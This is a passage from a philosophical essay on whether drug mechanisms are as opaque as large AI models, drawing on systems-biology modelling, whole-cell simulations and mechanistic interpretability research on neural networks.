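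Brigandt's clearest case is apoptosis, in which a damaged cell destroys itself. The process is carried out by enzymes called caspases, including caspase-3, which the cancer drug PAC-1 was supposed to activate. Thomas Eissing and colleagues simulated apoptosis with different initial amounts of a triggering caspase. When the initial amount was above a certain level, active caspase-3 rose and stayed high. Brigandt points out that these simulations do not explain why it would stay high if the trigger went away. This matters because a cell that stopped halfway through apoptosis would survive with damaged parts.

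Stefan Legewie and colleagues answered this question for a related pathway by calculating its steady states at each level of the trigger. As the trigger increases, the model cell passes a saddle-node bifurcation and moves to a state with a high level of caspase-3. It could return only by passing a second bifurcation, but there isn't one at any trigger concentration of zero or above, so the cell stays in that state even if the trigger disappears completely. Removing a feedback loop between two caspases from the model made the switch reversible.

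Yeast cells need a reversible switch for division because they must return to their starting state before dividing again. Katherine Chen and colleagues found that their model of the yeast cell cycle has two saddle-node bifurcations. The cell switches forward at one and back at the other. Because the two occur at trigger levels some distance apart, small fluctuations in the trigger do not make the cell flip back and forth.

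The same reasoning works for the protein in the earlier example, without calculating its amount at any moment. When the amount x is very small, the cell makes the protein at a rate of about x² and removes it at a rate of bx. For any positive b, removal is faster than production once x is small enough, so lowering b cannot bring the protein back from zero.

Brigandt seems right that bifurcation analysis adds something, even though researchers could also simulate withdrawing the trigger and see that the cell does not recover. The simulation would show this only for the cases they tried, whereas bifurcation analysis shows that the cell cannot recover at any level of the trigger, and why. The explanation still depends on the accuracy of the equations, and Brigandt accepts that these come from knowledge of the mechanism's parts and their organisation.

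If Brigandt is right, being unable to follow a mechanism's steps is not the same as being unable to understand it. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan knows every step of a computation but still might not grasp why a variable rose. Conversely, someone who has done a bifurcation analysis can know why a cell cannot return to its earlier state even if she has not followed it through any of the steps.

### Whether the mathematics is part of the schema

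Some philosophers have concluded that systems biology, the field that builds such models, does not give mechanistic explanations. Matthiessen rejects this in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*. He holds that mathematical modelling is one way biologists build and test mechanism schemas.

Matthiessen discusses how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that change its direction. When it detects more of an attractive chemical, it tumbles less and so keeps going. But if the concentration stays at the new level, the bacterium soon tumbles as often as before, which allows it to detect further changes. Biologists know the proteins involved and can draw them in a diagram, but Matthiessen concedes that the diagram cannot fully explain such precise adaptation.

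Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model that can. In a simplified version, one protein adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors at a constant rate r. Another protein, CheB, removes them at a rate cA, where A is the activity of the receptors. More activity means more tumbling. The number of tags m then changes at the rate

dm/dt = r − cA.

The attractive chemical lowers A, so tags accumulate. The tags raise A again, and m stops changing only when A = r/c. This formula does not include the concentration of the chemical, so activity always returns to the same level. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues tested the idea by changing the amounts of several of the proteins. This changed how long the bacteria took to adapt and how often they usually tumbled, but they still returned to their new usual rate after a change in the chemical. The formula implies this result, because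 more CheB raises c and lowers r/c, but r/c still does not depend on the chemical.

Engineers use the same arrangement, called integral feedback, in control systems. Pierre-Alain Braillard argued that appealing to integral feedback is a separate, non-causal type of explanation, in which a general design principle explains why the bacterium has its structure. Matthiessen objects that a thermostat can use integral feedback too, so the principle alone does not explain how *E. coli* works or what would happen if someone altered one of its proteins. Integral feedback also does not explain why another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, needs three systems for adapting and moves very poorly if researchers remove any two of them.

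Matthiessen is persuasive about what biologists need in order to intervene in a particular organism. But r/c does explain why the chemical's concentration makes no difference, and one can accept that explanation without accepting Braillard's claim that it is non-causal.

The dispute affects the second step of Ratti and Zuchowski's argument, about sketches and schemas. If schemas include equations, as Matthiessen thinks, the fact that diagrams cannot capture feedback is no evidence for this step. If schemas are only diagrams, that fact strongly supports the step, but the step then gives little support to the conclusion, because biologists also use equations.

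### What modellers settle for

These examples involve a few variables at a time, but the networks in a human cell have thousands. In *Modeling complexity*, MacLeod and Nersessian (2018) describe how researchers cope with larger networks. They spent five years observing and interviewing members of two systems biology laboratories. One only built computer models, while the other also did experiments. Most of the modellers had trained as engineers and knew little biology.

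One researcher was trying to improve a model of how the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* breaks down sugar. In experiments, the level of one substance peaked at about the same height however much glucose the bacterium received. The model reproduced this peak at the initial glucose level but not at higher ones. She calculated some of the concentrations by hand, one time step at a time, and realised that no plausible settings would fix the problem, because two other substances were rising and the first could not fall while they did. She looked for a mathematical function that would dampen their influence and left the biological explanation for later.

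Another modeller studied how poplar and alfalfa make lignin, a tough material that makes it harder to turn plants into biofuel. The pathway that biologists had accepted for almost 20 years could not produce the observed ratio between two types of lignin. His model worked once he added an unknown substance, which he called "X", that increased the production of one type and reduced that of the other. His experimental collaborators later confirmed the hypothesis.

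The lignin model succeeded, but it is less clear that it explained the mechanism. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley discuss it in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation* as a case where modellers mainly wanted control. Because the model relied on estimated values, it mostly showed which parts of the pathway one could change to reduce lignin.

The modellers spoke of having a "feel for the model", meaning they knew roughly what would happen if they changed something. MacLeod and Nersessian argue that working memory limits how large a model can be before its builder loses this feel. When a collaborator brought data showing changes of about 10% in almost every system of cystic fibrosis cells, the head of the modelling laboratory told him to start with a few well-studied pathways that supply the cell with energy. Many models in the field are medium-sized for similar reasons. Eberhard Voit and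 colleagues complain that most are too big for elegant mathematics and too small to represent a real cell or disease accurately.

The study is good evidence that modellers settle for partial understanding, but weaker evidence about why they do. It covers two laboratories, and the claim about working memory rests largely on interviews and on psychological experiments such as Hegarty's work with pulleys. The modellers also lacked data and could not always get the experiments they needed. Better measurements might have let them build larger models without any increase in working memory.

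The limits may also be changing. The biologist Richard Levins criticised attempts to model nature in full detail and wanted simplified models that people could understand. MacLeod has since argued that modern computing has freed biologists from the constraints Levins described. Computing has plausibly let them build bigger models, but a bigger model can still be harder to understand.

### Models of whole cells

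The largest models include almost everything in a cell. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first, of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and modelled each with the mathematics that suited it best. According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, the program calculates each process separately for one simulated second, then moves on to the next. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* reports that the model has 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications and that its code would fill almost 3,000 pages.

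The team simulated 128 normal cells. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that the simulated cells matched experimental data on how fast the bacteria divide, what they are made of and which genes are active.

Researchers have used the model to predict what happens when a cell lacks a gene, by deleting the gene from the model and running it. For *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models*, a team deleted each of 359 genes in turn and ran every altered cell ten times. The cell usually failed to divide without any one of 207 of these genes. For 41 genes, the cell divided in some runs but not others, because the model includes chance events, so the researchers used the most common result. Although they had the entire program, they learned what it would do by running it, and for some genes they needed more than one run.

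The newest whole-cell model also tracks where the molecules are. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium stripped down to little more than the genes it needs. It grows, copies its chromosome and divides in about 105 minutes. Particle.news' *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium’s Full Life Cycle* reports that simulating one cycle took six days on two graphics processors and that the simulated cells divided, on average, within about two minutes of the time real cells take. The team ran the model fifty times, and ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* says that every run differed slightly.

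This cell is about as simple as a living cell gets. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* reports that it has 452 protein-coding genes. The paper describes a separate, static model of the cell at half its normal diameter. Even at that size, the model contains 7,193 protein molecules and 34,693 small molecules.

Even here, biologists do not know what all the parts do. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* reports that in a close relative of this cell, nearly every protein is essential, but the function of about 15% of the genes is unknown. A model cannot represent unknown functions, even if it gets the timing of cell division right.

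### Opacity in the simulation and in the drug

Humphreys' definition of opacity fits these models as written. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that simulating one *Mycoplasma genitalium* cell takes about a day on one processor core. By the same rough estimate used for climate simulations, a person would need about 34,000 lifetimes to check one run.

Suppose researchers add an antibiotic to the model, run it, and conclude that the drug would kill the cell. The run is then part of their reason for believing this, so its steps are epistemically relevant even on Durán and Formanek's strict reading. The objection that a chain of causes in the body justifies nothing therefore does not apply to the run.

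But the opacity is in the computation. A biologist could know every protein in the model, what it does and how fast, and still need the computer to find out what the proteins do together. Whether she would then know every relevant element of the *mechanism* is debatable. On Humphreys' 2004 account, transparency also required understanding the steps in combination, and by that standard she would not. On a narrower reading, she would know the whole mechanism but be unable to calculate its result.

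Ratti and Zuchowski would need the broader reading to infer from an opaque simulation that the drug mechanism itself is opaque. They would also have to show that no one can replace the simulation with something a person can follow, such as a bifurcation analysis or a formula like r/c. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that they allow no such shortcut, but a mechanism is not irreducible merely because researchers currently study it by simulation.

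Not every drug needs a simulation to explain how it works. Pharmacologists can explain how aspirin disables a platelet by tracing a few steps. Lithium is more likely to need one, but researchers cannot yet build a convincing simulation of how it steadies mood because they do not know which of its effects to include.

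## Drug mechanisms compared with large AI models and their training

In the third step of their argument, Ratti and Zuchowski treat drug mechanisms as comparable in complexity to machine-learning models and their optimisation. But which of the two is more complex depends on what "complexity" means.

### Parts, kinds of part and length of description

Drug mechanisms and AI models are easiest to compare by their number of parts. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and many later models are larger. A mechanism with "millions of entities and activities" is nearer in size to AlexNet, a 2012 image-classification network with about 60 million weights. The count for the body is much higher if it includes individual molecules, since a single human cell contains billions of protein molecules.

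The body has far more kinds of parts than a language model. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and a biologist who knows how a sodium channel opens has learned very little about an unrelated enzyme. In a language model, every weight multiplies a number, and a few types of component repeat through dozens of layers. This uniformity is a bit misleading, though, because training gives identical components different functions.

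Neither count shows how long a description has to be before someone can use it to answer a question. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, over 100 billion times as many as GPT-3 has weights. Yet its pressure P follows from

PV = NkT,

where V is the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero and k a constant. If someone heats a sealed bottle of air from 20°C to 50°C, T rises from 293 to 323 kelvin and the pressure rises by about 10%. Nobody has to follow a single molecule to work this out, so the fact that a mechanism has millions of entities settles little.

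A defender of the footnote could fairly reply that a gas is a special case. The gas law is short because the molecules are interchangeable and their individual motions average out. In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver called this "disorganized complexity" and contrasted it with the "organized complexity" of living things, whose parts have different roles. A kidney cell and a trained network both have organized complexity. The gas example shows that a system with many parts can have a short description, but it doesn't show that cells or networks have one.

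The length also depends on the question. The gas law does not give the position of any molecule, and listing the position and velocity of every molecule in the bottle would take about 1.5 × 10^23 numbers.

A short description can also be useless. Mathematicians sometimes measure the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π look random but have low complexity by this measure, because a few lines of code will print them. A network trained to do arithmetic also has a very short description, because the training program, a rule for generating the sums and the starting weights are enough to reproduce it exactly. Someone who has all three still does not know how the network adds, so an *adequate* description has to be one a person can use to answer the question.

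A process can be too long for anyone to survey even when its method is known, as an example in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* shows. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The program checked 1,834 cases and ran for over a month. Nobody can survey that run step by step, but Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case the program was checking and by what method. A neural network trained on the same task might finish in a minute, but nobody could say what method it had used.

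| | Parts | Kinds of part | A question with a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litre of air | 2.5 × 10^22 molecules | a few gases | What happens to the pressure on heating? |
| Human cell | billions of protein molecules | thousands of proteins | Why does a low dose of aspirin disable platelets for days? |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion weights | a few components, repeated | How does the loss fall as such models grow? |

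### What researchers can read and repeat

AI models have a great advantage over patients as objects of study. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers know the equations that govern a network's training and can record every weight and every neuron's output throughout. In most sciences of complex systems, researchers have to infer the equations from observations.

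At one weight a second, a person would need about 3,200 years to read 100 billion weights. A field of 20,000 researchers could do it in 58 days, but they would not learn from this what the weights do. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes that a deep network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but its logic is mostly "semantically unintelligible", meaning that people cannot say how its parts contribute to the result in terms they recognise.

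Researchers can also repeat a model's run exactly, if they control for small rounding differences between machines. They can change one number inside the model, run the same input again and see what difference it makes. Pharmacologists cannot give the same patient a first tablet of spironolactone twice, once with a working aldosterone receptor and once without. They have to compare groups of patients instead, or study cells and animals that may differ from patients in ways that matter.

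Only people with a model's weights have this access. Companies keep the weights of many commercial models secret, so outside researchers may know less about these models than their developers do.

Simon and colleagues conclude that the central obstacle to a theory of deep learning is "complexity", not "opacity". They use "opacity" to mean that something is hidden. Humphreys' definition also covers ignorance caused by complexity, so a network can be fully open to inspection and still be opaque in his sense.

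Even if lithium's mechanism and a language model were equally complex by some measure, lithium's mechanism would be harder to understand, because researchers cannot see most of what happens in a living patient's brain. This supports Ratti and Zuchowski's conclusion about drugs in one way, but because of poor access rather than the complexity they cite.

### The training rule and the path it produces

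The rule for training a network fits on one line:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, hence the minus sign.

The philosopher Florian Boge, whom Ratti and Zuchowski cite, treats *how* a network changes in response to data and *what* it has learned as two independent dimensions of opacity. The first is much like the opacity of computer simulations, since in both cases people know the rule but cannot follow the whole computation.

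Training a large AI model produces even more values to read than running a climate model. If training a model with 100 billion weights takes a million steps, its weights take on 10^17 values in total. At one value a second, reading them all would take one person about 3.2 billion years, or about 160,000 years if the field's 20,000 people shared the work.

But a long path can have a short description. In the earlier example of a network with one weight, the weight started at 1 and moved towards 3. Each step removed 40% of the remaining distance, so after t steps the weight was

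w = 3 − 2 × 0.6^t.

This formula gives the whole path, and anyone can use it to find the weight after ten steps (2.99) without calculating the first nine.

Training follows a stranger path with two weights, because each weight's gradient depends on the other weight. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v. The input is 1, the right answer is 3, both weights start at 0.01, and the step size is again 0.05. While both weights are tiny, their gradients are small, so neither weight changes much at each step.

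| Step | Output (u × v) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.90 |
| 25 | 2.97 |

The output barely changed for ten steps and then suddenly improved, with no sudden change in the rule or the weights, which each grew by about 30% a step from the start. Simon and colleagues count networks of this type, called deep linear networks, among the "solvable settings" that suggest a theory is possible. But useful networks also apply a non-linear function at each layer, and nobody has a formula for the whole path their weights take during training.

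Researchers have nevertheless found regularities in the training of large networks. In the one-weight example, the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes) is 8, and training is stable only if the step size is below 2/8, or 0.25. With a bigger step, the weight overshoots by more each time. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when real networks train on all their data at once, the curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the step size, and hovers there. This finding describes the course of training, and people can use it without tracing each step.

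Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, discuss the philosopher Anders Søgaard's notion of *training opacity*, in which experts cannot say how the data led to the model's weights, such as why a given weight ended up at 0.37. They attribute this opacity to sensitivity to the training data, which Stein and Raidl also describe, and to the order in which the examples arrive.

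A drug's mechanism of action has no obvious counterpart to optimisation. Training is the process that made a network what it is. The nearest thing in biology is the evolution of the aldosterone receptor, and a pharmacologist can explain what spironolactone does without knowing how the receptor evolved. Ratti and Zuchowski could reply that they are only comparing amounts of complexity, which can be done for any two processes, but then the comparison gives no reason to think that what makes training hard to understand also applies to the drug.

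### What a trained model has learned

Philosophers disagree less about the opacity of the trained model, but they use the word "opacity" in several senses. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the system follows, *structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out, and *run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data and hardware. Someone can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, so a person who knows the program perfectly may still not know why one run went wrong.

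Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the network learns. Programmers know the first because they wrote it. Someone with the weights of a small network could trace every neuron's response to a photograph and predict how the network will classify it, without knowing why it gets the answer right or how much each neuron contributed. In Creel's terms, this person lacks functional transparency about the second algorithm.

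The division applies fairly well to drugs. Knowing a drug's mechanism of action is like functional transparency, while knowing why one patient's potassium rose dangerously last week would be run transparency.

Søgaard asks whether size makes networks opaque, as Ratti and Zuchowski need to assume. He tests this by enlarging a type of model that everyone considers transparent. A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions, and a small one is easy to follow. Søgaard argues that one with millions of questions would exceed anyone's short-term memory, so experts could not say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, which he calls *inference opacity*. Such a tree would not have training opacity, because one can still calculate any single entry from the data.

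This supports the footnote better than anything in it, but the support depends on the words "in general". A balanced tree with a million endpoints is only about 20 questions deep, since 2^20 is just over a million. Someone can therefore explain one patient's diagnosis by reading off about 20 answers, even though the tree as a whole is opaque. Duede, following the philosopher John Zerilli, similarly says that people can work out what each relation means in some very complex models, although they cannot fathom the model as a whole.

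A neural network is usually more opaque than a large decision tree because an input passes through most of the network rather than down a single branch. Something other than size therefore contributes to its opacity. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* attributes the opacity to the network's huge number of dimensions, its non-linear functions, and the automatic, partly random process that set its weights.

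Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, call another part of the problem representational opacity. Networks form internal representations of their inputs that can be hard to interpret. Ratti quotes Alvarado and Humphreys' remark that some "have features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts". In most scientific models, each variable stands for one thing, such as a concentration, but in a neural network many neurons may together represent one feature of the input, and each neuron may help represent many features.

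A tiny case shows how this is possible. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features, A, B and C, which rarely occur together. It can use three patterns of activity:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has the same value for B and C, so nobody can interpret it on its own. Someone who knows the three patterns can interpret the two neurons together. Multiplying their activity by pattern B, number by number, and adding the results gives about 1 when B is present and −0.5 when only A or C is. If B and C occur together, they interfere, and the result for each is only about 0.5. Researchers call this use of more patterns than neurons superposition. Large models have thousands of neurons per layer and room for far more patterns that barely interfere.

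Parts of the body can also have several roles, as the enzyme GSK-3 does. But GSK-3 does not represent anything, so biologists do not have to work out its meaning. To the extent that a model is opaque because people cannot interpret its representations, the comparison does not show that drug mechanisms are opaque too. Drugs that act on the mind may be an exception. An account of how lithium steadies mood might have to explain how the brain represents threats or rewards, and those representations could be as hard to interpret as a model's.

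### Small networks that researchers have taken apart

If models had no usable short descriptions, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for them, would presumably have found none. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers in the field are looking for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. The notions of sketch and schema should therefore apply to networks too.

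The best-known early success came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network had a little over 200,000 weights and was trained on only 30% of the possible sums.

Nanda and colleagues found that it treats the numbers as angles. In outline, it works like this:

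1. The network turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places the number on a circle.
2. It combines the two inputs by means of school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right remainder.

One value of k is not enough, because the best wrong answer then scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network used five values. Each gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out. The network still got the sums right when the researchers deleted everything except these five frequencies from its signals, but failed when they deleted only these five.

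They also explained much of the network's grokking, the late and sudden improvement that Stein and Raidl discuss. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the trigonometric method while its answers to new sums were still poor. Those answers improved suddenly only in the last stage, when the network discarded what it had memorised.

The three steps above are a mechanism schema, with blanks for the values of k. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different values, so a list of one network's weights would be of little use for understanding another. The schema covers many of these networks, but not all. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported later in 2023 that some networks trained on the same task use a related but different method, which they called the "pizza". Someone who assumed that every such network used the clock method would have had only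 a how-possibly account of some of them.

Half a page is thus enough to explain how the network adds, even though it has over 200,000 weights. This is strong evidence that a system with many parts need not be opaque, but weak evidence about language models, because addition has a neat mathematical structure that most of what people write about lacks.

A half-page explanation may also leave out something that matters, and Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2024. They trained small networks to pick the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove that the networks were usually right. One can always do this by checking every possible list, which for four numbers with 64 possible values each means 64^4, or about 17 million, lists. That proof is exact but very long, and it requires no understanding of how the network works. Someone who knows that the network attends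 to the largest number and copies it can cover many lists at once, which shortens the proof.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding let the researchers guarantee higher accuracy. This gives "short adequate description" an exact meaning, at least for toy networks.

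It also revealed a serious obstacle to proofs, which is that even in these networks, a good explanation leaves many small, patternless irregularities unexplained. Suppose it leaves out 100 terms, each at most 0.01 in size. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 1. Over many layers, these allowances can grow until the proof guarantees nothing. The explanation may therefore describe the network's normal behavior correctly but still be too weak to support a proof.

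### Circuits in language models

Researchers have since tried to find mechanisms in models that people use. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a replacement for parts of the model. The replacement used 30 million features, many of which the researchers could label. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph showing which features had influenced which others.

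In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph. This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step.

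Anthropic's researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs were partial, with "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to capture and no explanation of what makes the model attend to particular earlier words. Such a graph is a mechanism sketch in the strict sense, but it is less misleading than Watson's diagram of protein synthesis because its gaps are marked. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and the figure of a quarter does not measure how much of the model they understood.

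OpenAI researchers took a different approach in November 2025, training language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of a model, or circuit, that could do a given task, such as ending a piece of text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that began it. In one model, one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and a later component copied the type to the end. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality.

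Such models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and they do not explain the models already in use. The researchers made a process easier to understand by replacing it with another, as with San Pedro's pendulum. Biologists did something similar when they reduced a bacterium's genome to make JCVI-syn3A. People can learn a lot about the originals from simplified systems, but someone has to check that the originals work the same way.

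Surveys from 2026 suggest that scale is still a major obstacle. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", and warn that the gap between models' capabilities and people's understanding of how they work may widen as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models have too many features for researchers to find circuits by hand, and suggests using models to interpret their predecessors. This approach could produce explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it also raises the question of whether a machine can know something on our behalf.

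Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with what the findings prove. Researchers often test a component of a model by disabling it, but other components can partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies with the input. Neuroscientists know this problem well. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. Backups of this kind also make mutual manipulability an unreliable test in biology.

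Hu and colleagues also point out that a network's activity can be divided into features in more than one way. When researchers repeat the search with a different random start, they may find different features, although the larger spaces that the features occupy are more stable. Similarly, a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training, or between models of different sizes, while the components that carry it out change.

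Pharmacologists can check each other's findings more easily than interpretability researchers can. The aldosterone receptor is a separate molecule with the same basic structure in nearly everyone, so a laboratory in Japan can check what one in Brazil found. Two groups of interpretability researchers who study the same model cannot assume that they are even describing the same parts.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true set of parts. They recommend choosing whichever division best helps people explain, predict or control the behaviour in question. This advice is sensible, but it makes it harder to say when an explanation is complete, since a new question may require a different division.

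### Whether large models have short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that researchers should stop expecting to explain large models from their smallest parts. They based this partly on the field's record. Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the company's 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held up only partly when they changed the answer labels. In March 2025 the company's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, after simpler methods did better at spotting harmful requests.

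The other part is an argument about complex systems. A large model can take up a terabyte of storage, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that anyone can compress it into an account a person could grasp without losing what matters. They suggest studying models from the top down, by looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to things like honesty, much as meteorologists forecast storms without following individual molecules.

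Williams and colleagues reply that interpretability is not reductionist in the way this suggests, because mechanisms have levels, and a pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism just as a heart can. They are right about what "mechanism" means, and this narrows the disagreement, since Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to study models' insides. But it does not answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression, because a description in terms of high-level parts might still be far too long.

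The record does not settle that argument either. Results from before the end of 2025 are old in this field, and pharmacologists failed to explain aspirin for much longer than anyone has worked on language models. But the failures show that success with addition did not carry over easily to larger models.

Simon and colleagues predict a theory of how networks learn, which they call "learning mechanics". It would describe averages and totals, as physicists do for a gas. As evidence they give solvable cases such as deep linear networks, simplifications that appear when networks become infinitely wide or deep, patterns that recur in very different networks, and simple laws found by experiment. Under one such law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a language model's loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is its number of weights, provided that it has enough data and computing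 power. Ten times as many weights should then cut the loss by about 16%, whatever the values of the individual weights.

Such laws make it hard to maintain that a system with billions of interacting parts cannot be described briefly. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for some small or artificial networks, and they compare a theory that included every detail to a map as large as the world. They leave the study of particular mechanisms to interpretability, which they would like to become the biology of deep learning while their own theory becomes its physics.

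Simon and colleagues could still get their theory even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that nobody will ever have a short account of everything inside a large model. Kaplan's law predicts how much a bigger model will improve on average, but it cannot explain why Claude answered "Austin". Similarly, doctors who know a drug's dose-response curve without knowing its mechanism can predict the usual effect of a dose, but they cannot explain why one patient responded differently.

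## Whether the opacity holds in principle or only in practice

Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that mechanisms of action are essentially opaque "at least in practice". With this odd phrase, they could mean any of these:

- Nobody knows the whole mechanism yet.
- No human could ever know all of it, given how much people can remember and how long they live.
- No possible knower could know all of it, however intelligent or long-lived.

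A mechanism that no one currently understands is opaque, but it may not be essentially opaque, as the case of aspirin shows. The claim that humans could never understand a mechanism matches Humphreys' definition of essential opacity, which concerns what is impossible given the nature of the knower. The claim that no possible knower could understand it goes beyond that definition, since something other than a human might understand a mechanism that humans cannot.

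Ratti and Zuchowski seem to be making a claim about human limits. They write that a human "qua cognitive agent" is unlikely ever to understand a very complex mechanism fully, though "unlikely" is weaker than "impossible", the word in the definition. Elsewhere in the paper, when they compare drugs with opaque AI, they need only a much weaker claim. There they describe the opacity of drugs as a pervasive lack of knowledge about how many molecules work, and there is good evidence that we currently lack this knowledge.

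*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* uses "opaque in principle" differently, so that it can also cover systems for which the relevant mathematics or natural laws "may not (yet) be known". By that standard, aspirin's mechanism was opaque in principle until Vane explained it in 1971, though most people don't use "in principle" that way.

### What Humphreys meant by impossible

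In the 2009 article, Humphreys argued that computers force philosophers to distinguish what scientists can do in practice from what they could do only in principle. Frigg and Reiss had imagined a future computer that could calculate all the states of a system instantly. Humphreys called this "a philosophical fantasy". A weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting, even if it would eventually give the right answer.

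He thought arguments about what is possible in principle were suitable for showing that some kinds of knowledge are impossible. But he argued that philosophers have to choose their idealisations of a knower carefully, as some economists did when they replaced perfectly rational agents with more realistic ones. On this view, limits set by human nature are real limits, so if someone would need 400,000 lifetimes to check a simulation, it doesn't help that a person who lived that long could do it.

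Humphreys also combined the footnote's two seemingly conflicting ideas. While explaining essential opacity, he wrote that "no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand" most simulations. So Ratti and Zuchowski's phrase has a precedent, and it makes sense if "in practice" means "for beings like us".

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Carlos Zednik reads the impossibility in Humphreys' account of opacity as practical rather than logical, since it depends on an agent's limited time, money, computing power and other resources. Zednik infers that techniques for analysing AI systems can "reduce the scope of the impossible" by helping people use those resources better, though some systems may stay opaque even when researchers use the most powerful techniques.

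This reading fits "in practice" well but "given the nature of X" badly, because a research budget is not part of anybody's nature. It would be strange if a large grant could stop a mechanism from being *essentially* opaque. It seems better to treat human memory and lifespan as fixed, and colleagues, tools and money as changeable. The claim about human limits then depends on how far colleagues and tools can make up for what one person lacks.

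### Dividing the work

Scientists in a single field rarely study a mechanism alone. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, point out that cytologists, anatomists and electrophysiologists use different tools to study cells. They compare the resulting account of a mechanism to a mosaic to which each field adds pieces.

In the notation used earlier for Humphreys' definitions, a group G could know a process P in two ways:

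- Somebody in the group knows each relevant element: ∀e ∈ R(P) ∃X ∈ G K(X, e, t).
- One member knows them all: ∃X ∈ G ∀e ∈ R(P) K(X, e, t).

A field can understand how a drug works even if no single researcher in it does. Similarly, probably no single engineer knows every part of an airliner, but it is natural to say that the manufacturer knows how the plane works.

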